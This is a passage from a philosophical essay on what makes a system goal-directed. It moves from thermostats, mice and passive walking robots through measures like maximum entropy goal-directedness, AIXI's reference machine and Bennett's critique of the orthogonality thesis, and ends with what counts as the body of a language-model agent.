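Moving the system's boundary can turn a goal into a means. If we draw it around the box on the wall, with its dial, strip and switch, the thermostat acts by closing a switch, and the heater is part of its surroundings. If we include the heater, heating becomes something the system does, and the heater is one of its means. If we also include the householder, who turns the dial to be comfortable, the original goal of a room at 20 °C becomes a means to her comfort.

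Similarly, the gas on its own has a goal but no visible means of reaching it. If we add the demon and the door but leave out the demon's memory, the entropy still falls, and the door is the means. Abel and colleagues recall the physicist Niels Bohr's simpler example of a person holding a stick. We can count the stick as part of the person, who acts and feels with it, or as part of the surroundings.

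This shows that the division between goal and means depends on where we draw the system's boundary, but not that observers invent it. A suitcase might weigh 8 kg with its contents and 3 kg without them. Both weights are objective, though we have to say what we are weighing. Likewise, the householder and the heating system can both have goals, and a room at 20 °C can be the heating system's goal and a means for the householder.

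Abel and colleagues anticipate that people may regard the boundary as a special case, because choosing it is choosing which system to discuss. They therefore argue that the other conditions for agency, such as adaptation, also depend on a frame of reference. A thermostat adapts in the sense that its output changes with the temperature, but not in the sense that its rule changes. This is a good reason to say which sense we mean, but once we have, whether the thermostat adapts no longer depends on our choice. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is purely philosophical and leave a formal proof to later work.

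### Rajcic and Søgaard's objections to tests for goals

Researchers who want to know whether an AI system has developed a goal of its own would like a test that doesn't depend on how an observer describes the system. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that no test of behaviour or internal states can measure goal-directedness objectively.

The main behavioural measure that Rajcic and Søgaard criticise is maximum entropy goal-directedness, which scores how well we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it is optimising a given utility function. The standard example is a mouse in a grid that may be looking for cheese. They imagine a grid without cheese, where no route is better than any other, so we can't distinguish a mouse that wants cheese from one that is wandering about. They also replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows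 the mouse whichever way it goes. They regard such cases as technical problems that researchers could fix, for instance by first measuring what a system is capable of and then comparing its behaviour with the best it could do.

They think it is harder to say exactly what the goal is. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and it might want to eat now or be content to wait. We can test some of these possibilities by swapping the cheese for another food, just as an experimenter could offer the falcon a dead vole. But we can always add another detail to the description of a goal, so no finite set of tests excludes every alternative.

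Other agents complicate the calculation. If two mice are competing for the cheese and one moves away from it, the other has to guess whether its rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Each mouse's best move depends on what it expects of the other, and known methods for solving such problems quickly become too slow as the number of possible decisions grows. This is a serious practical difficulty, but it doesn't show that the mice have no definite goals. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves point out that failing to measure something isn't evidence that it's absent.

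Looking inside the system has different problems. Two systems could pursue the same goal by different mechanisms, so a test that detects the goal in one may miss it in the other. An inner state may also not specify the whole goal. A mouse that has learned to look for something yellow may be searching for cheese without representing it as cheese, and an astronaut flying to the Evening Star is flying to Venus even if she doesn't know they are the same planet.

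Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained other classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. With enough data to judge, these classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard take this as a sign that networks don't encode goals directly, but admit that the choice of classifier might explain the result. The experiment is weak evidence against inner goals in general, because sorting points into two classes is hardly pursuing a goal and because the classifiers used raw weights. Rajcic and Søgaard say that the tests by Xu and Rivera, which they criticise, instead use a network's activations, the values it computes while it runs.

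They think a score shows how well a formal model fits a system, so they don't conclude that measurement is pointless. But they would rather watch AI systems in realistic simulations to see whether features such as persistence emerge.

### Predictions in new conditions

An observer chooses which descriptions of a system to compare and how to test them, but can be wrong about how well each one fits, because that depends on what the system does. In the corridor, "the robot wants the charger" and "the robot goes straight on and turns left at walls" fitted equally well. Suppose we put the robot in the northern part of the corridor, heading north, and move the charger to the western end, behind the robot but where it can still detect it. If the robot wants the charger, it will probably turn round, go south, and turn right at the bend. The device model gives turning round a probability of 1/30,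 and turning right at a wall the same. If the robot does both, the agent model is 27 × 27, or 729, times better at predicting this trip, and the probability that the robot is an agent rises from 0.5 to about 0.999.

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering agents*, make this sort of change part of their definition of an agent, which is roughly a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. A companion post, also called *Discovering Agents*, gives the example of a rock that happens to be the ideal size for reducing the flow of water through a pipe. The rock isn't an agent by this definition, because it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider. Abel and colleagues note that whether a system counts as an agent still depends on which variables an observer includes in a causal model. But an observer who leaves out the width of the pipe will make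 worse predictions about the rock and the pipe.

This reply lets us use what we know about the inside of a system. *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux*, an online post that defends the intentional stance, says that knowledge of a system's structure is probably necessary, because it may be the only practical way to find out what the system will do. If we opened the robot and found a receiver tuned to the charger's signal, we would have good reason to expect it to turn round before we moved the charger. New conditions won't decide between every pair of descriptions, since Brown and Jones could go on predicting Ella equally well for the rest of her life.

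The thermostat may be less of a borderline case than it appeared. Suppose an electrician connects its switch to an air conditioner by mistake. On a cold day, an agent that wanted a warm room might close the switch at first, but would open it again as the room got colder. The thermostat keeps it closed, as the simple rule "close the switch when the room is below the setting" predicts. If the system also includes the electrician, who eventually notices the cold and corrects the wiring, then "keep the room near the setting" predicts better over a few days. An observer can choose either boundary for the system, but the wiring and the electrician determine which description predicts better within it.

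## Is restricting behaviour enough?

A thermostat's wiring limits what the thermostat can do, wherever an observer draws its boundary. Bennett thinks that limits of this kind already make a body goal-directed. One objection is that a boulder has such limits too, since it can't heat a room or roll uphill. If having them is enough, then the boulder is goal-directed, and so is everything else that exists.

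Bennett accepts much of this, including the point about granite. He counts everything that lasts as an adaptation, though he finds this "a bit unsatisfying". We wanted to know what a falcon has that a marble lacks. It can't be a body, since both have one, and a word that applies to everything doesn't distinguish them.

People who study physical computation face a similar problem in deciding whether a thrown rock computes its own path just by following physical laws. *Autonomous Physical Computation* (2026) argues that it doesn't. An observer can match the rock's positions to symbols afterwards, but the rock has no organised way of taking in or giving out information, and no robust states that change as the steps of a calculation require. On this account, natural systems may still compute, but they have to do more than obey the laws of physics. Goal-directedness also seems to require more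 than obeying these laws, though we then have to say what more.

### Degrees and kinds

One reply is that goal-directedness comes in degrees, and that a rock has very little of it. Bennett (2023) suggests something like this in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* when he says that an organism can learn "more specific goal directed behaviours" on top of those its body already gives it.

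This reply needs a scale that puts the boulder below the falcon. Counting what each body rules out puts the boulder above the falcon, because the boulder rules out nearly everything a falcon can do. Bennett's own measure of how well a body suits a task, its utility, is greatest when the body's vocabulary contains every fact, so that the body leaves nothing out. No finite body could have such a vocabulary, and Bennett advises designers to look for high utility with a small vocabulary. But restriction still counts against a body on this measure, and he calls the body a bottleneck on intelligence. It would be odd if the thing that makes a body goal-directed also made it worse at serving goals.

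The other reply is that there are different kinds of goal-directedness. Bennett already separates organisms, which act to stay alive, from rocks, which don't. He also separates organisms that have only fixed reflexes from those that can acquire new behaviour during their lives. *Why Is Anything Conscious?* (Bennett, Welsh and Ciaunica) adds a ranking by "orders of self". The lowest systems merely react. The next can tell the changes they cause from the changes they only observe, those above them can model how an audience will interpret them, and the highest have a lasting identity that lets them plan far ahead.

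These differences are real, but none of them concerns whether a body restricts behaviour. An animal with a few fixed reflexes and a piece of granite both restrict behaviour, but only the animal does something to stay alive. Bennett could call both goal-directed in different senses, but then in calling the granite goal-directed he would be saying only that it is a physical thing.

### Restricted compared with what?

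A train is more restricted than a car but less restricted than a lighthouse. To say how much a body restricts behaviour, we have to choose a comparison set, the wider range of behaviours against which we measure the restriction. This applies to Bennett's bodies too. The robot that can't turn left seems restricted because we can imagine robots that can.

Maximum entropy goal-directedness, the measure that Rajcic and Søgaard criticised, makes this choice explicit. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) designed it in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* as a formal version of Dennett's intentional stance. Roughly, it measures how much better a goal-based model predicts a system's choices than uniform random guessing does.

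To calculate it, we choose a utility function, such as +1 for getting some cheese and −1 for missing it. For each average level of success that a mouse could achieve, we then find the most random behaviour that would achieve it. This produces a family of models, which includes a mouse that wanders aimlessly, one that usually finds the cheese and one that never misses. Using a whole family matters because a clumsy mouse can want cheese as much as an expert one. We pick the model that best predicts what the mouse does, and compare it with a model that gives every option the same probability. In symbols:

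MEG = max E[ Σ ( log *p*(*d*) − log(1/*n*) ) ]

Here *d* is the choice the mouse makes, *n* is the number of options it has, and *p*(*d*) is the probability that a goal-based model assigns to that choice in the circumstances. The sum covers all the mouse's decisions, E is the average over what the mouse actually does, and max selects the best model in the family. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

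Suppose the cheese is on the left or the right, and the mouse goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best goal-based model gives this a probability of 0.8, and its average log probability is −0.50. The average for a coin toss is −0.69, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, and so would one that always went away from it, since its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues say that anyone who dislikes this result could give such behaviour a negative score.

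The score also falls as a goal gets easier, since success is weak evidence of aiming at a goal when it would have been hard to fail. In one experiment, an agent had to cross a grid of 4 by 10 squares without falling off a cliff. When the researchers enlarged the target from one square to as many as four, the best possible behaviour scored lower with respect to that target, because more ways of moving would have done well.

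### Three toy mice at a crossroads

This has an awkward consequence for bodies that have few ways to fail. For example, three clockwork mice might stand at a crossroads where the cheese is always to the north. The first can go in any of four directions, the second can go only north or south, and the third has wheels that take it only north. All three go north every time and reach the cheese.

The goal-based model predicts every journey with certainty, and log 1 is zero, so each score depends only on the number of options. The four-way mouse scores log 4, or 1.39 nats, because the goal-based model gives its journey four times the probability that chance does. The two-way mouse scores log 2, or 0.69 nats. The one-way mouse scores log 1, or zero, because chance also predicts its journey perfectly. These are the highest possible scores for a single decision with four, two and one options.

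The one-way mouse gets the most help from its body in reaching the cheese, but it scores zero. A defender of Bennett could say that we have chosen the wrong comparison set and should compare this mouse with other clockwork mice, which could have gone in any of four directions. It would then score 1.39 as well, although neither the mouse nor its journey has changed.

If we compare a body with other bodies, we can make its score as high as we want by adding whatever bodies we like to the comparison set. The boulder in the stream could have come to rest in any of a thousand places. If we count them all as options, the boulder scores log 1000, or 6.91 nats, for the goal of being exactly where it is. That is about five times the four-way mouse's score. MacDermott and colleagues avoid some goals invented to fit a system's behaviour by defining goals over outcomes and leaving out the system's own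 actions. But the boulder's position is also an outcome, so this doesn't exclude the goal we gave it.

It is also unclear whose goal the larger score would measure. The one-way mouse differs from the other mice in the design of its wheels, which it didn't choose. If a toymaker fitted them because the cheese was to the north, their design is evidence of what she wanted, but if she fitted them because they were the only wheels in the shop, it isn't evidence of anyone's goal.

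Even the number of options can be hard to settle. Suppose the four-way mouse's steering jams so that it always goes north. If we count it as having four options and always picking north, it scores 1.39. If we count the jam as part of its body, it has one option and scores zero. We can't tell from its journeys which description to use. But if we move the cheese to the east, a mouse that is after cheese will turn east, while the jammed mouse and the one-way mouse will keep going north.

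MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their score applies only to the conditions in which it is measured, and suggest that changing those conditions might separate true goals from spurious ones. They also point out that a low score doesn't show that a system has no goal. A score of zero therefore doesn't prove that the one-way mouse isn't goal-directed. It means only that the mouse's journeys north give us no reason to think that it is, and its journeys after we move the cheese give us a reason to think that it isn't.

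### Bodies that walk on their own

A body that corrects its own course without sensors or a program is a fairer test of Bennett's idea than a clockwork mouse, which has no way to correct a mistake.

In 1990, the engineer Tad McGeer showed that a pair of legs can walk down a gentle slope without a motor or control system. The legs swing like pendulums from the hip, and gravity replaces the energy they lose whenever a foot hits the ground. Once started, they settle into a steady walk and return to it after a small disturbance.

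McGeer explained how this works with a simpler device, a wheel without a rim that rolls from the end of one spoke to the next. Suppose the wheel has eight spokes, all its weight is at the hub, and it is rolling down a slope of 5 degrees. When a new spoke lands, the hub changes direction and loses some of its speed. With spokes 45 degrees apart, the wheel keeps half of its kinetic energy. If *K* is its kinetic energy just after one impact and *E* is the energy it gains by rolling downhill to the next, then its kinetic energy after the next impact is (*K* + *E*)/2. Over repeated impacts, *K* therefore settles at *E*, where the wheel gains as much energy between impacts as it loses at each one.

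If a knock takes away 20 per cent of this energy, the shortfall falls to 10 per cent after the next impact and 5 per cent after the one after that. The effect of an extra push fades in the same way. But to keep rolling on this slope, the wheel needs about 69 per cent of *E* to lift its hub over the spoke it is standing on. It recovers from a knock of 25 per cent, but after one of 40 per cent it falls back, rocks from spoke to spoke and comes to rest. So the wheel is persistent only within a narrow range, and nothing in it represents rolling.

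In 2005, Steve Collins and colleagues reported on robots that use the same principle to walk on level ground, with small motors in place of the slope. One way to compare walking machines is to divide the energy each uses by its weight times the distance it covers. The result was about 0.2 for the robot that Collins and Andy Ruina built at Cornell University, roughly the same as for a person, so walking one metre took as much energy as lifting the robot's weight by 20 centimetres. Collins and colleagues estimated 3.2 for Honda's humanoid robot Asimo, sixteen times as much. Asimo's motors controlled its joints closely throughout each step, while the Cornell robot mostly let its legs swing and pushed off at the ankle. But Asimo could also climb stairs and turn corners, which the Cornell robot wasn't designed to do.

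These machines are good evidence that a body can do work that people usually credit to a controller. Bennett is right that we can't explain what a machine achieves from its software alone. If we put the Cornell robot's simple controller into a body with stiff hips, the robot would presumably fall over.

But it is harder to say that a passive walker aims to walk. MacDermott and colleagues' measure scores choices, and the walker makes none. Its legs are remarkable, since most pairs of legs would fall over on the same ramp, but McGeer chose their shape. The steady walk is an attractor, like the resting place of a marble in a bowl. If the ramp ends at a cliff, the walker will keep walking and go over the edge.

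After the knock of 40 per cent, the wheel stays at rest on two spokes, and this state is stable too. Because we wanted the wheel to roll, we say that it recovers from the smaller knock and fails after the larger one. Physically, neither stable state is better than the other.

### Goals that make failure possible

Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, make this complaint about attractors in general. If a goal is simply the state in which a system ends up, they argue, then no system can fail to reach its goal, and the main goal of every living thing is to die.

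They still treat a goal as a kind of constraint, but propose that it is a *second-order* one, which organises the habits and movements that other constraints make possible. A knee joint limits a leg's movements in the same way all day, while wanting a ginger ale affects which movements a person makes next. In their example, a guest at a party looks in the fridge and the pantry, walks to a shop and finally finds the drink in a café. Once he has it, the constraint dissolves and another takes its place, such as finding his favourite glass. The wheel's steady roll never dissolves in this way, because the wheel has no other behaviour to switch to.

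For Barandiaran and Rama, behaviour is teleological only if the goal shapes it from beginning to end. If someone out walking comes across a 50-euro note, the walk wasn't directed at the note, but bending down to pick it up is. While the behaviour lasts, the agent must be able to compensate for disturbances and find other routes to the goal. Barandiaran and Rama give most weight to what happens at the end. After a success, the agent should move on to something else. After a failure, it should try again in a way that makes sense, or give up and turn to another goal. A faulty washing machine doesn't meet this condition, because it runs the same programme over and over.

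Barandiaran and Rama's main case is an error that infants make between about 8 and 12 months of age. An adult hides a toy in one place, A, and the infant finds it. After several rounds, the adult hides the toy in another place, B, while the infant watches. A few seconds later, the infant still searches at A. The movement ends where earlier movements did, so if the end state were the goal, the infant would have succeeded. Barandiaran and Rama explain the error as a conflict between the habit of reaching to A and a short-term memory of the toy at B. They cite an experiment in which infants looked at other people more often straight after searching in the wrong place, which suggests that the infants had expected to find the toy.

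Posture also matters, since infants who stand up to search at B do better than those who sit. Presumably both groups want the toy equally, so posture affects how well an infant pursues its goal rather than which goal it has.

Barandiaran and Rama still need to explain why an ending counts as a failure for the system and not just for an onlooker. They answer that organisms, unlike tables or cars, have to keep producing the conditions for their own existence. The heart's function is to pump blood because the liver, the lungs and the rest of the body depend on this, and the heart depends on them in turn. They think an animal's habits depend on one another in a similar way, so a failure in one part of its life can threaten the rest.

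### Blood clots in the wrong place

Blood clotting is a useful test of this idea because it involves no beliefs or desires. Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mistakes in action* that goal-directed activity differs from other activity in that it can go well or badly. A clot should form when there is an injury, form quickly enough, and stop growing in time. The animal may bleed to death if no clot forms, and a clot that forms at the wrong time may block an artery.

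Hill and colleagues explain how such mistakes can happen. Platelets, the cell fragments that start a clot, can't detect an injury directly. They have a receptor for a sequence of three amino acids that repeats along collagen, a protein that blood normally doesn't touch. An injury exposes the collagen, so the sequence is a reliable *marker* of injury. But platelets respond to the marker whether or not a clot would help. Mimicry works for the same reason, because the mimic carries a marker that an animal uses to recognise something else.

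Platelets are a better argument against restriction than the boulder was. They have the same receptors and obey the same chemistry in a cut finger as in a coronary artery, yet a clot in the finger may save the animal and a clot in the artery may kill it. Even if we knew everything that a platelet's structure rules out, we couldn't say which clot was the mistake without knowing what each one does to the animal.

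Hill and colleagues also separate being goal-directed from having a goal. They think people often treat the two as the same and so decide in advance what mechanism must be at work. A bird may build its nest by following simple rules or by using memory and learning, and they want biologists to find out which. Building the nest is goal-directed in either case. If they are right, goal-directedness doesn't require a represented goal, but it doesn't follow that a body is enough, because goal-directedness also requires a standard that the activity can fail to meet.

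### What it takes to have a body

The organismic view also changes what it means to be embodied. In *Glamour muscles*, Beaulieu and Kriegman (2023) argue that having a body and moving isn't enough to make a robot embodied in the important sense. A living body has to keep rebuilding itself, and it can change what it senses and does along the way. But an engineer decides in advance what counts as a robot's inputs and outputs. Beaulieu and Kriegman compare such robots to muscles built up for show.

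Beaulieu and Kriegman give the example of a phone whose owner programs it to beep more and more urgently as the battery runs down. If she ignores it, she can plug it in the next day and it will work as before. They add that an embodied system must act to hold off its own disintegration. Being perishable isn't enough, since a soufflé is perishable but does nothing to prevent its collapse. They conclude that a program that can't move might, in the right conditions, be more embodied than a robot that walks and talks. By their standard, McGeer's walker has a body but isn't embodied.

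In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) describe goal-directedness as maintenance that favours a system's continued viability. Stability alone doesn't distinguish a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell, because all of them can return to a stable pattern. A person sets the thermostat's target temperature, whereas a cell makes the membrane and enzymes that keep it going and falls apart if it stops making them. A candle flame is closer to the cell than the thermostat is, because it melts the wax that feeds it, but it doesn't make its own wick. López-Díaz and Gershenson reserve "agency" for systems that can also anticipate what is coming and act on it.

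### Does this exclude machines by definition?

If goals belong only to systems that maintain themselves, then thermostats, torpedoes and chess programs have none. This looks like a stipulation. When a torpedo turns left after a ship turns left, we explain the movement by what the torpedo is aimed at, just as we do with a shark. The shark will starve if it keeps missing, but that doesn't seem to help explain a particular turn.

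Barandiaran and Rama partly concede the point. They allow that an artefact may be goal-directed towards an end that its designer or user sets, but say that it isn't "genuinely teleological". A torpedo can then be goal-directed without maintaining itself, so their account covers only when a goal is the system's own, and not what goal-directedness requires. López-Díaz and Gershenson contrast the internal purposes of organisms with the external purposes of tools, but they don't think this contrast alone separates every organism from every possible machine.

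A defender could reply that the definition isn't arbitrary, because it lets us identify who has failed. When a torpedo misses, the navy has failed and the torpedo has lost nothing. That is a good reason to say that missing doesn't matter to the torpedo, but not to deny that the torpedo was aimed at the ship. A thermostat that holds a room at 26 °C with its dial at 20 is also missing its target, although nothing bad will happen to it.

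It would be strange if a small amount of danger were enough to give a machine a goal. Suppose two identical robot vacuum cleaners return to their chargers when their batteries are low. An engineer then replaces one robot's memory chip with a chip that loses everything when the power fails. A power failure would now erase that robot's memory, but it still goes to the charger for the same reasons and by the same route. Beaulieu and Kriegman could agree that the new chip doesn't give the robot a goal, because they require a system to be able to reorganise itself in response to the danger. However, a machine might meet that requirement. They cite experiments, including some by the cyberneticist Gordon Pask, in which a component became sensitive to something in its surroundings when its supply of energy for growth depended on that sensitivity. So their view excludes most existing machines but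 not necessarily all possible ones.

Survival is also a poor guide to many of organisms' goals. Hill and colleagues mention self-sacrifice, and claim only that some goals are survival goals. A woman on hunger strike, for example, is pursuing a goal that may kill her. Barandiaran and Rama could say that she is maintaining her identity as a protester, since on their account a web of habits can maintain itself just as a body can. But if whatever a person cares about counts as part of the self she maintains, we can't use self-maintenance to identify her goals without first finding out what she cares about.

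The argument from error doesn't depend on survival. It requires a standard that a system can fail to meet. The need to stay alive supplies one, but so does a dial that controls a heater, or a rat's representation of the food it is working for. A body's restrictions can't supply one, because a body can only do what its restrictions allow.

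## Can an AI system's goals be separated from the machine that carries them out?

The standard that an AI system's behaviour can fail to meet is usually in its software. People often assume that software keeps the same goals when it is moved to another machine. Someone who copies a chess program from an old laptop to a new one expects it to try to win on both. Bennett thinks this assumption repeats an old mistake about minds and bodies.

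### Computational dualism

René Descartes held that mind and body are different substances that affect each other through the pineal gland, a small organ in the brain. Bennett argues that AI researchers treat software as the mind and hardware as the body, with an interpreter in place of the gland to turn a program's instructions into physical events. He calls this *computational dualism*. In his view, software is only a state of hardware, so two computers that are identical down to every bit must be running the same software.

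The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton has called ordinary computation "immortal", because a program can outlive any machine that runs it. Bennett (2025), in *How to Build Conscious Machines*, replies that copying a program only creates a new instance, which is as mortal as the last. This is true of instances, but it doesn't settle whether a goal survives the copying. If someone copies a shopping list and burns the original, the new list will last only as long as its paper, but it has the same items.

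To show that goals can't be separated from machines, Bennett therefore needs a case in which running the same program on a different machine changes its goal, or at least how well it performs. His main example is AIXI.

### AIXI and its reference machine

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI in 2000 as an ideal learning agent. At each step it takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. It aims to collect as much reward as possible over time, with later rewards usually counting for less. No real computer could run AIXI, but Hutter meant it to show how well any agent could do.

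AIXI starts with no information about which environment it is in, so it assigns a weight to every environment that a computer program could describe, giving more weight to those with shorter descriptions. An environment whose shortest description is *K* bits long gets a weight of 2^(−*K*), which is about a thousandth for 10 bits and a millionth for 20. AIXI adjusts these weights as it makes observations and always takes the action with the highest expected reward.

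The length of a description depends on the language, though, as it did for the programs that predicted the twitching robot. In Bennett's example, a program that prints the first hundred Fibonacci numbers is much shorter in a language with a built-in command for them. AIXI therefore needs a *reference machine*, an idealised computer that determines what counts as a program and how long it is. For an agent that only predicts a sequence, changing the reference machine adds at most a fixed number of mistakes.

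Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that there is no such guarantee for an agent that acts. For any rule of behaviour that a computer could follow, however foolish, they construct a reference machine that makes AIXI expect that it will probably never get any reward again if it breaks the rule. If AIXI considers this ten times as likely as the alternative, in which breaking the rule has no special penalty, it can expect at most 1/11 (about 0.09) of the maximum reward from breaking the rule. It will follow the rule as long as it expects more than that from doing so.

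AIXI will also never discover its mistake, because the two hypotheses predict the same observations as long as it obeys the rule. In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, the agent gets a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and the rule gets only every third bit right. AIXI follows the rule and averages a reward of 1/3 per bit, while random guessing would average 1/2. AIXI does succeed at this task if it maximizes only the next reward, because a threat about the future then doesn't affect its choices.

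Shane Legg and Hutter had earlier defined an agent's intelligence as the reward it can expect across all computable environments, with each environment weighted according to a reference machine. AIXI gets the highest score if the test uses the same reference machine as AIXI, but it can score close to the minimum if the test uses a different one. Any rule a computer could follow, even "do nothing", gets nearly the highest score under some reference machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is only a relative theory of intelligence.

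They regard the machines in their proofs as unnatural, but could not give a satisfactory definition of a natural one. We might require that a reference machine and some ordinary machine can each imitate the other with a short program. But in an example much like the one above, the bad machine needs only four extra bits to imitate the ordinary one. The length of the program the ordinary machine needs to imitate the bad one depends partly on how complicated the rule is, and a foolish rule can be very simple. We would also still have to choose the ordinary machine. Making the agent explore more helps, though exploring can be wasteful or dangerous.

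### From AIXI to all software

Bennett generalises this result with three functions. *f*₁ is a program, *f*₂ is the interpreter that turns it into behaviour, and *f*₃ is the world in which that behaviour succeeds or fails. The outcome is *f*₃(*f*₂(*f*₁)), so it depends on *f*₂(*f*₁) and not on *f*₁ alone. Bennett concludes that any claim about how well *f*₁ performs by itself is subjective.

A robot vacuum cleaner's program might output 1 when the charger is ahead and 0 when it is behind. In one robot, 1 drives the wheels forward and 0 drives them backward. In another, the motor's wires are crossed, so 1 drives the wheels backward and 0 drives them forward. The same program takes the first robot to its charger and the second away from it, so we can't say how good the program is at reaching chargers until we know which robot it is in.

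"Subjective" seems the wrong word for this. Whether a key opens a door depends on the lock, but for any given key and lock, the answer doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Bennett's own solution is to assess the program, the interpreter and the world together, which treats performance as objective once we have specified all three.

It is also doubtful that AIXI's reference machine is a body, although Bennett calls it a form of embodiment. The reference machine determines how likely AIXI rates each environment before it observes anything, so it is more like a set of prior assumptions. A programmer who built an approximation to AIXI could write those assumptions into the software and run it on any ordinary computer. Bennett could correctly reply that the assumptions must still be physically present somewhere, but then the result depends on the software's content at least as much as on the hardware.

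### Does the machine determine the goal, or only success?

AIXI aims to maximise its expected reward whichever reference machine it uses. The reference machine changes what AIXI expects. Similarly, a woman who wants to be rich but believes every investment would ruin her may keep her savings under the mattress and stay poor. She has the same goal as a successful investor but different beliefs. The result about the foolish rule therefore shows that AIXI's success depends on the reference machine, but not that its goal does.

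A bad enough reference machine can also stop AIXI from pursuing its goal. Leike and Hutter construct one for a version of AIXI that counts rewards over only a limited number of steps. With this machine, AIXI expects the same reward from every action, as if a coin toss before each move decided whether to reverse it. Its choices then depend entirely on how it breaks ties. Maximising reward is still its aim by definition, but the aim no longer affects what it does.

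Sensors are a better argument for Bennett, because they can change the goal itself. Suppose a vacuum cleaner's program steers to increase the reading on input 3. If input 3 is a receiver for the charger's signal, the robot heads for the charger. If a technician connects a light sensor there instead, the same program steers the robot toward the window. AIXI's reward is also just a number arriving on an input, and what it measures depends on what someone has connected to that input.

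Software alone therefore doesn't always determine what a system is aimed at, and how much it determines depends on the program. If the program follows a fixed rule, the robot with crossed wires will keep driving away from its charger, like the thermostat that an electrician connected to an air conditioner. A better program might detect that the signal was getting weaker and reverse its outputs, so either robot would reach its charger. No program could work in every possible body, but a goal is easier to separate from a machine if the system would keep pursuing it after parts of the machine changed.

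### The orthogonality thesis

If goals depend heavily on the machine, this may affect a well-known claim about intelligent machines. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that nearly any level of intelligence could be combined with nearly any final goal, meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. He calls this the *orthogonality thesis* because it treats intelligence and goals like two axes at right angles on a graph. For example, an extremely intelligent machine might have the sole final goal of counting the grains of sand on Boracay.

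By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at predicting, planning and working out how to reach an end. He discusses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the ordinary way unless they will happen on a Tuesday. This man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild pain on any other day. Parfit considered such a preference irrational, but Bostrom's argument requires only that the man could still be an excellent planner. Bostrom also argues that even if there are moral facts that would motivate anyone who fully understood them, a machine could plan well without being able to understand them.

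The thesis has exceptions. A very simple machine might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom also says the thesis is about what is logically possible, and that giving a machine a particular goal might still be very difficult in practice.

His view of software is nearly the opposite of Bennett's. He expects that advanced software agents could easily change bodies or copy themselves exactly, so they might have little reason to preserve any particular body. They might also exchange memories and skills. He suggests that, for some purposes, it might be better to tell such agents apart by their final values than by their bodies, personalities or memories.

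### Bennett's attempted refutation

In the first version of his abstract, Bennett describes his target as the "strong orthogonality thesis", that intelligence and goals are independent. The proof in his doctoral thesis uses the three functions again, but *f*₃ now gives 1 if the behaviour satisfies the goal and 0 if it doesn't. Applied to a vacuum cleaner, it goes roughly as follows:

1. For any goal, there is a body that satisfies it whatever software we install. If the goal is to be at the charger, the body could be a vacuum cleaner on a track that slopes down to the charger.
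2. For any program, there is also a body that makes it fail, such as a vacuum cleaner without wheels.
3. Intelligence therefore depends on embodiment.
4. Now suppose the program and body are fixed, and the robot falls downstairs. We can choose a goal that this behaviour satisfies, such as being at the bottom of the stairs.
5. But the behaviour limits our choice, since it doesn't satisfy the goal of staying upstairs.
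6. Goals therefore depend on embodiment too.
7. Since intelligence depends on embodiment, and embodiment is goal-directed, intelligence is inevitably goal-directed.

The first two steps have a small gap, because no body can satisfy an impossible goal, such as squaring the circle, and no body can fail at a goal that every behaviour satisfies. Bennett could close the gap by excluding such goals.

A more serious problem is that *f*₃ measures success, which isn't what Bostrom means by intelligence. The vacuum cleaner on the track succeeds without planning anything. A chess grandmaster with both arms in plaster and no voice would lose on time, but she wouldn't be any worse at working out good moves. In the second half of the proof, Bennett similarly infers the goals a system has from the goals its behaviour satisfies. The robot at the bottom of the stairs satisfies the goal of being there, but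 that gives us no reason to think it had that goal.

Even if every step were sound, the conclusion would be compatible with Bostrom's thesis, which doesn't claim that a mind could exist without a body or a goal. To refute Bostrom, Bennett would need to find an ordinary goal and a level of intelligence that no possible machine could combine, because Bostrom can use a different machine for each combination. Similarly, a book can be about nearly any subject in nearly any language, though nobody can translate a printed copy without changing the ink on its pages. The first step of Bennett's proof, that any goal has some body that achieves it, even supports Bostrom a little, although that body needn't be intelligent.

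Bennett has a stronger case if the strong thesis says that we can change a particular machine's goal without affecting its abilities. This was false of Bob, the animal rights advocate on the factory farm, whose compassion affected how well he worked. It is also false of a robot that can't represent the new goal. *arguing orthogonality published form*, an online defence of Bostrom's thesis, suggests that "efficiency" is a better word than "intelligence". But a machine built to count sand might do that efficiently and be very slow at calculating digits of pi, so giving it that second goal would make it less efficient. Bostrom could reply that some other machine would calculate pi efficiently, but that doesn't help an engineer who wants to change the goal of the machine she already has.

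### What is the body of a language-model agent?

A *language model* writes text by repeatedly predicting the next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. Its *weights* are the numbers, learned in training, that determine its predictions. A language-model agent is a language model connected to software that carries out some of what the model writes, such as a command, and gives the model the result as more text. Several parts of such an agent could count as its body.

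The most obvious candidate for the machine is the chips the model runs on. If an engineer moves the model to different chips that perform the same calculations, it will write the same text, perhaps at a different speed. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, use this to answer the objection that every computer is embodied. They regard the physical form as an implementation of the computation, not a property of it, because one computer can replace another without changing the result. Bennett would rightly insist that the model always needs some chips, but we learn little about what an agent can do from knowing which ones it has.

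The weights are more like the state of a nervous system, because they determine how the model responds to what it receives. They do nothing unless a computer runs them. The output tokens are like movements, since everything the agent does begins as text. The prompt, which is the text the model receives, is partly like a thermostat's dial because it contains the instruction. It may also describe the agent's situation, which makes it partly like a sense. If the agent can save notes and read them later, it can use them to continue a job when the model no longer receives the earlier text.

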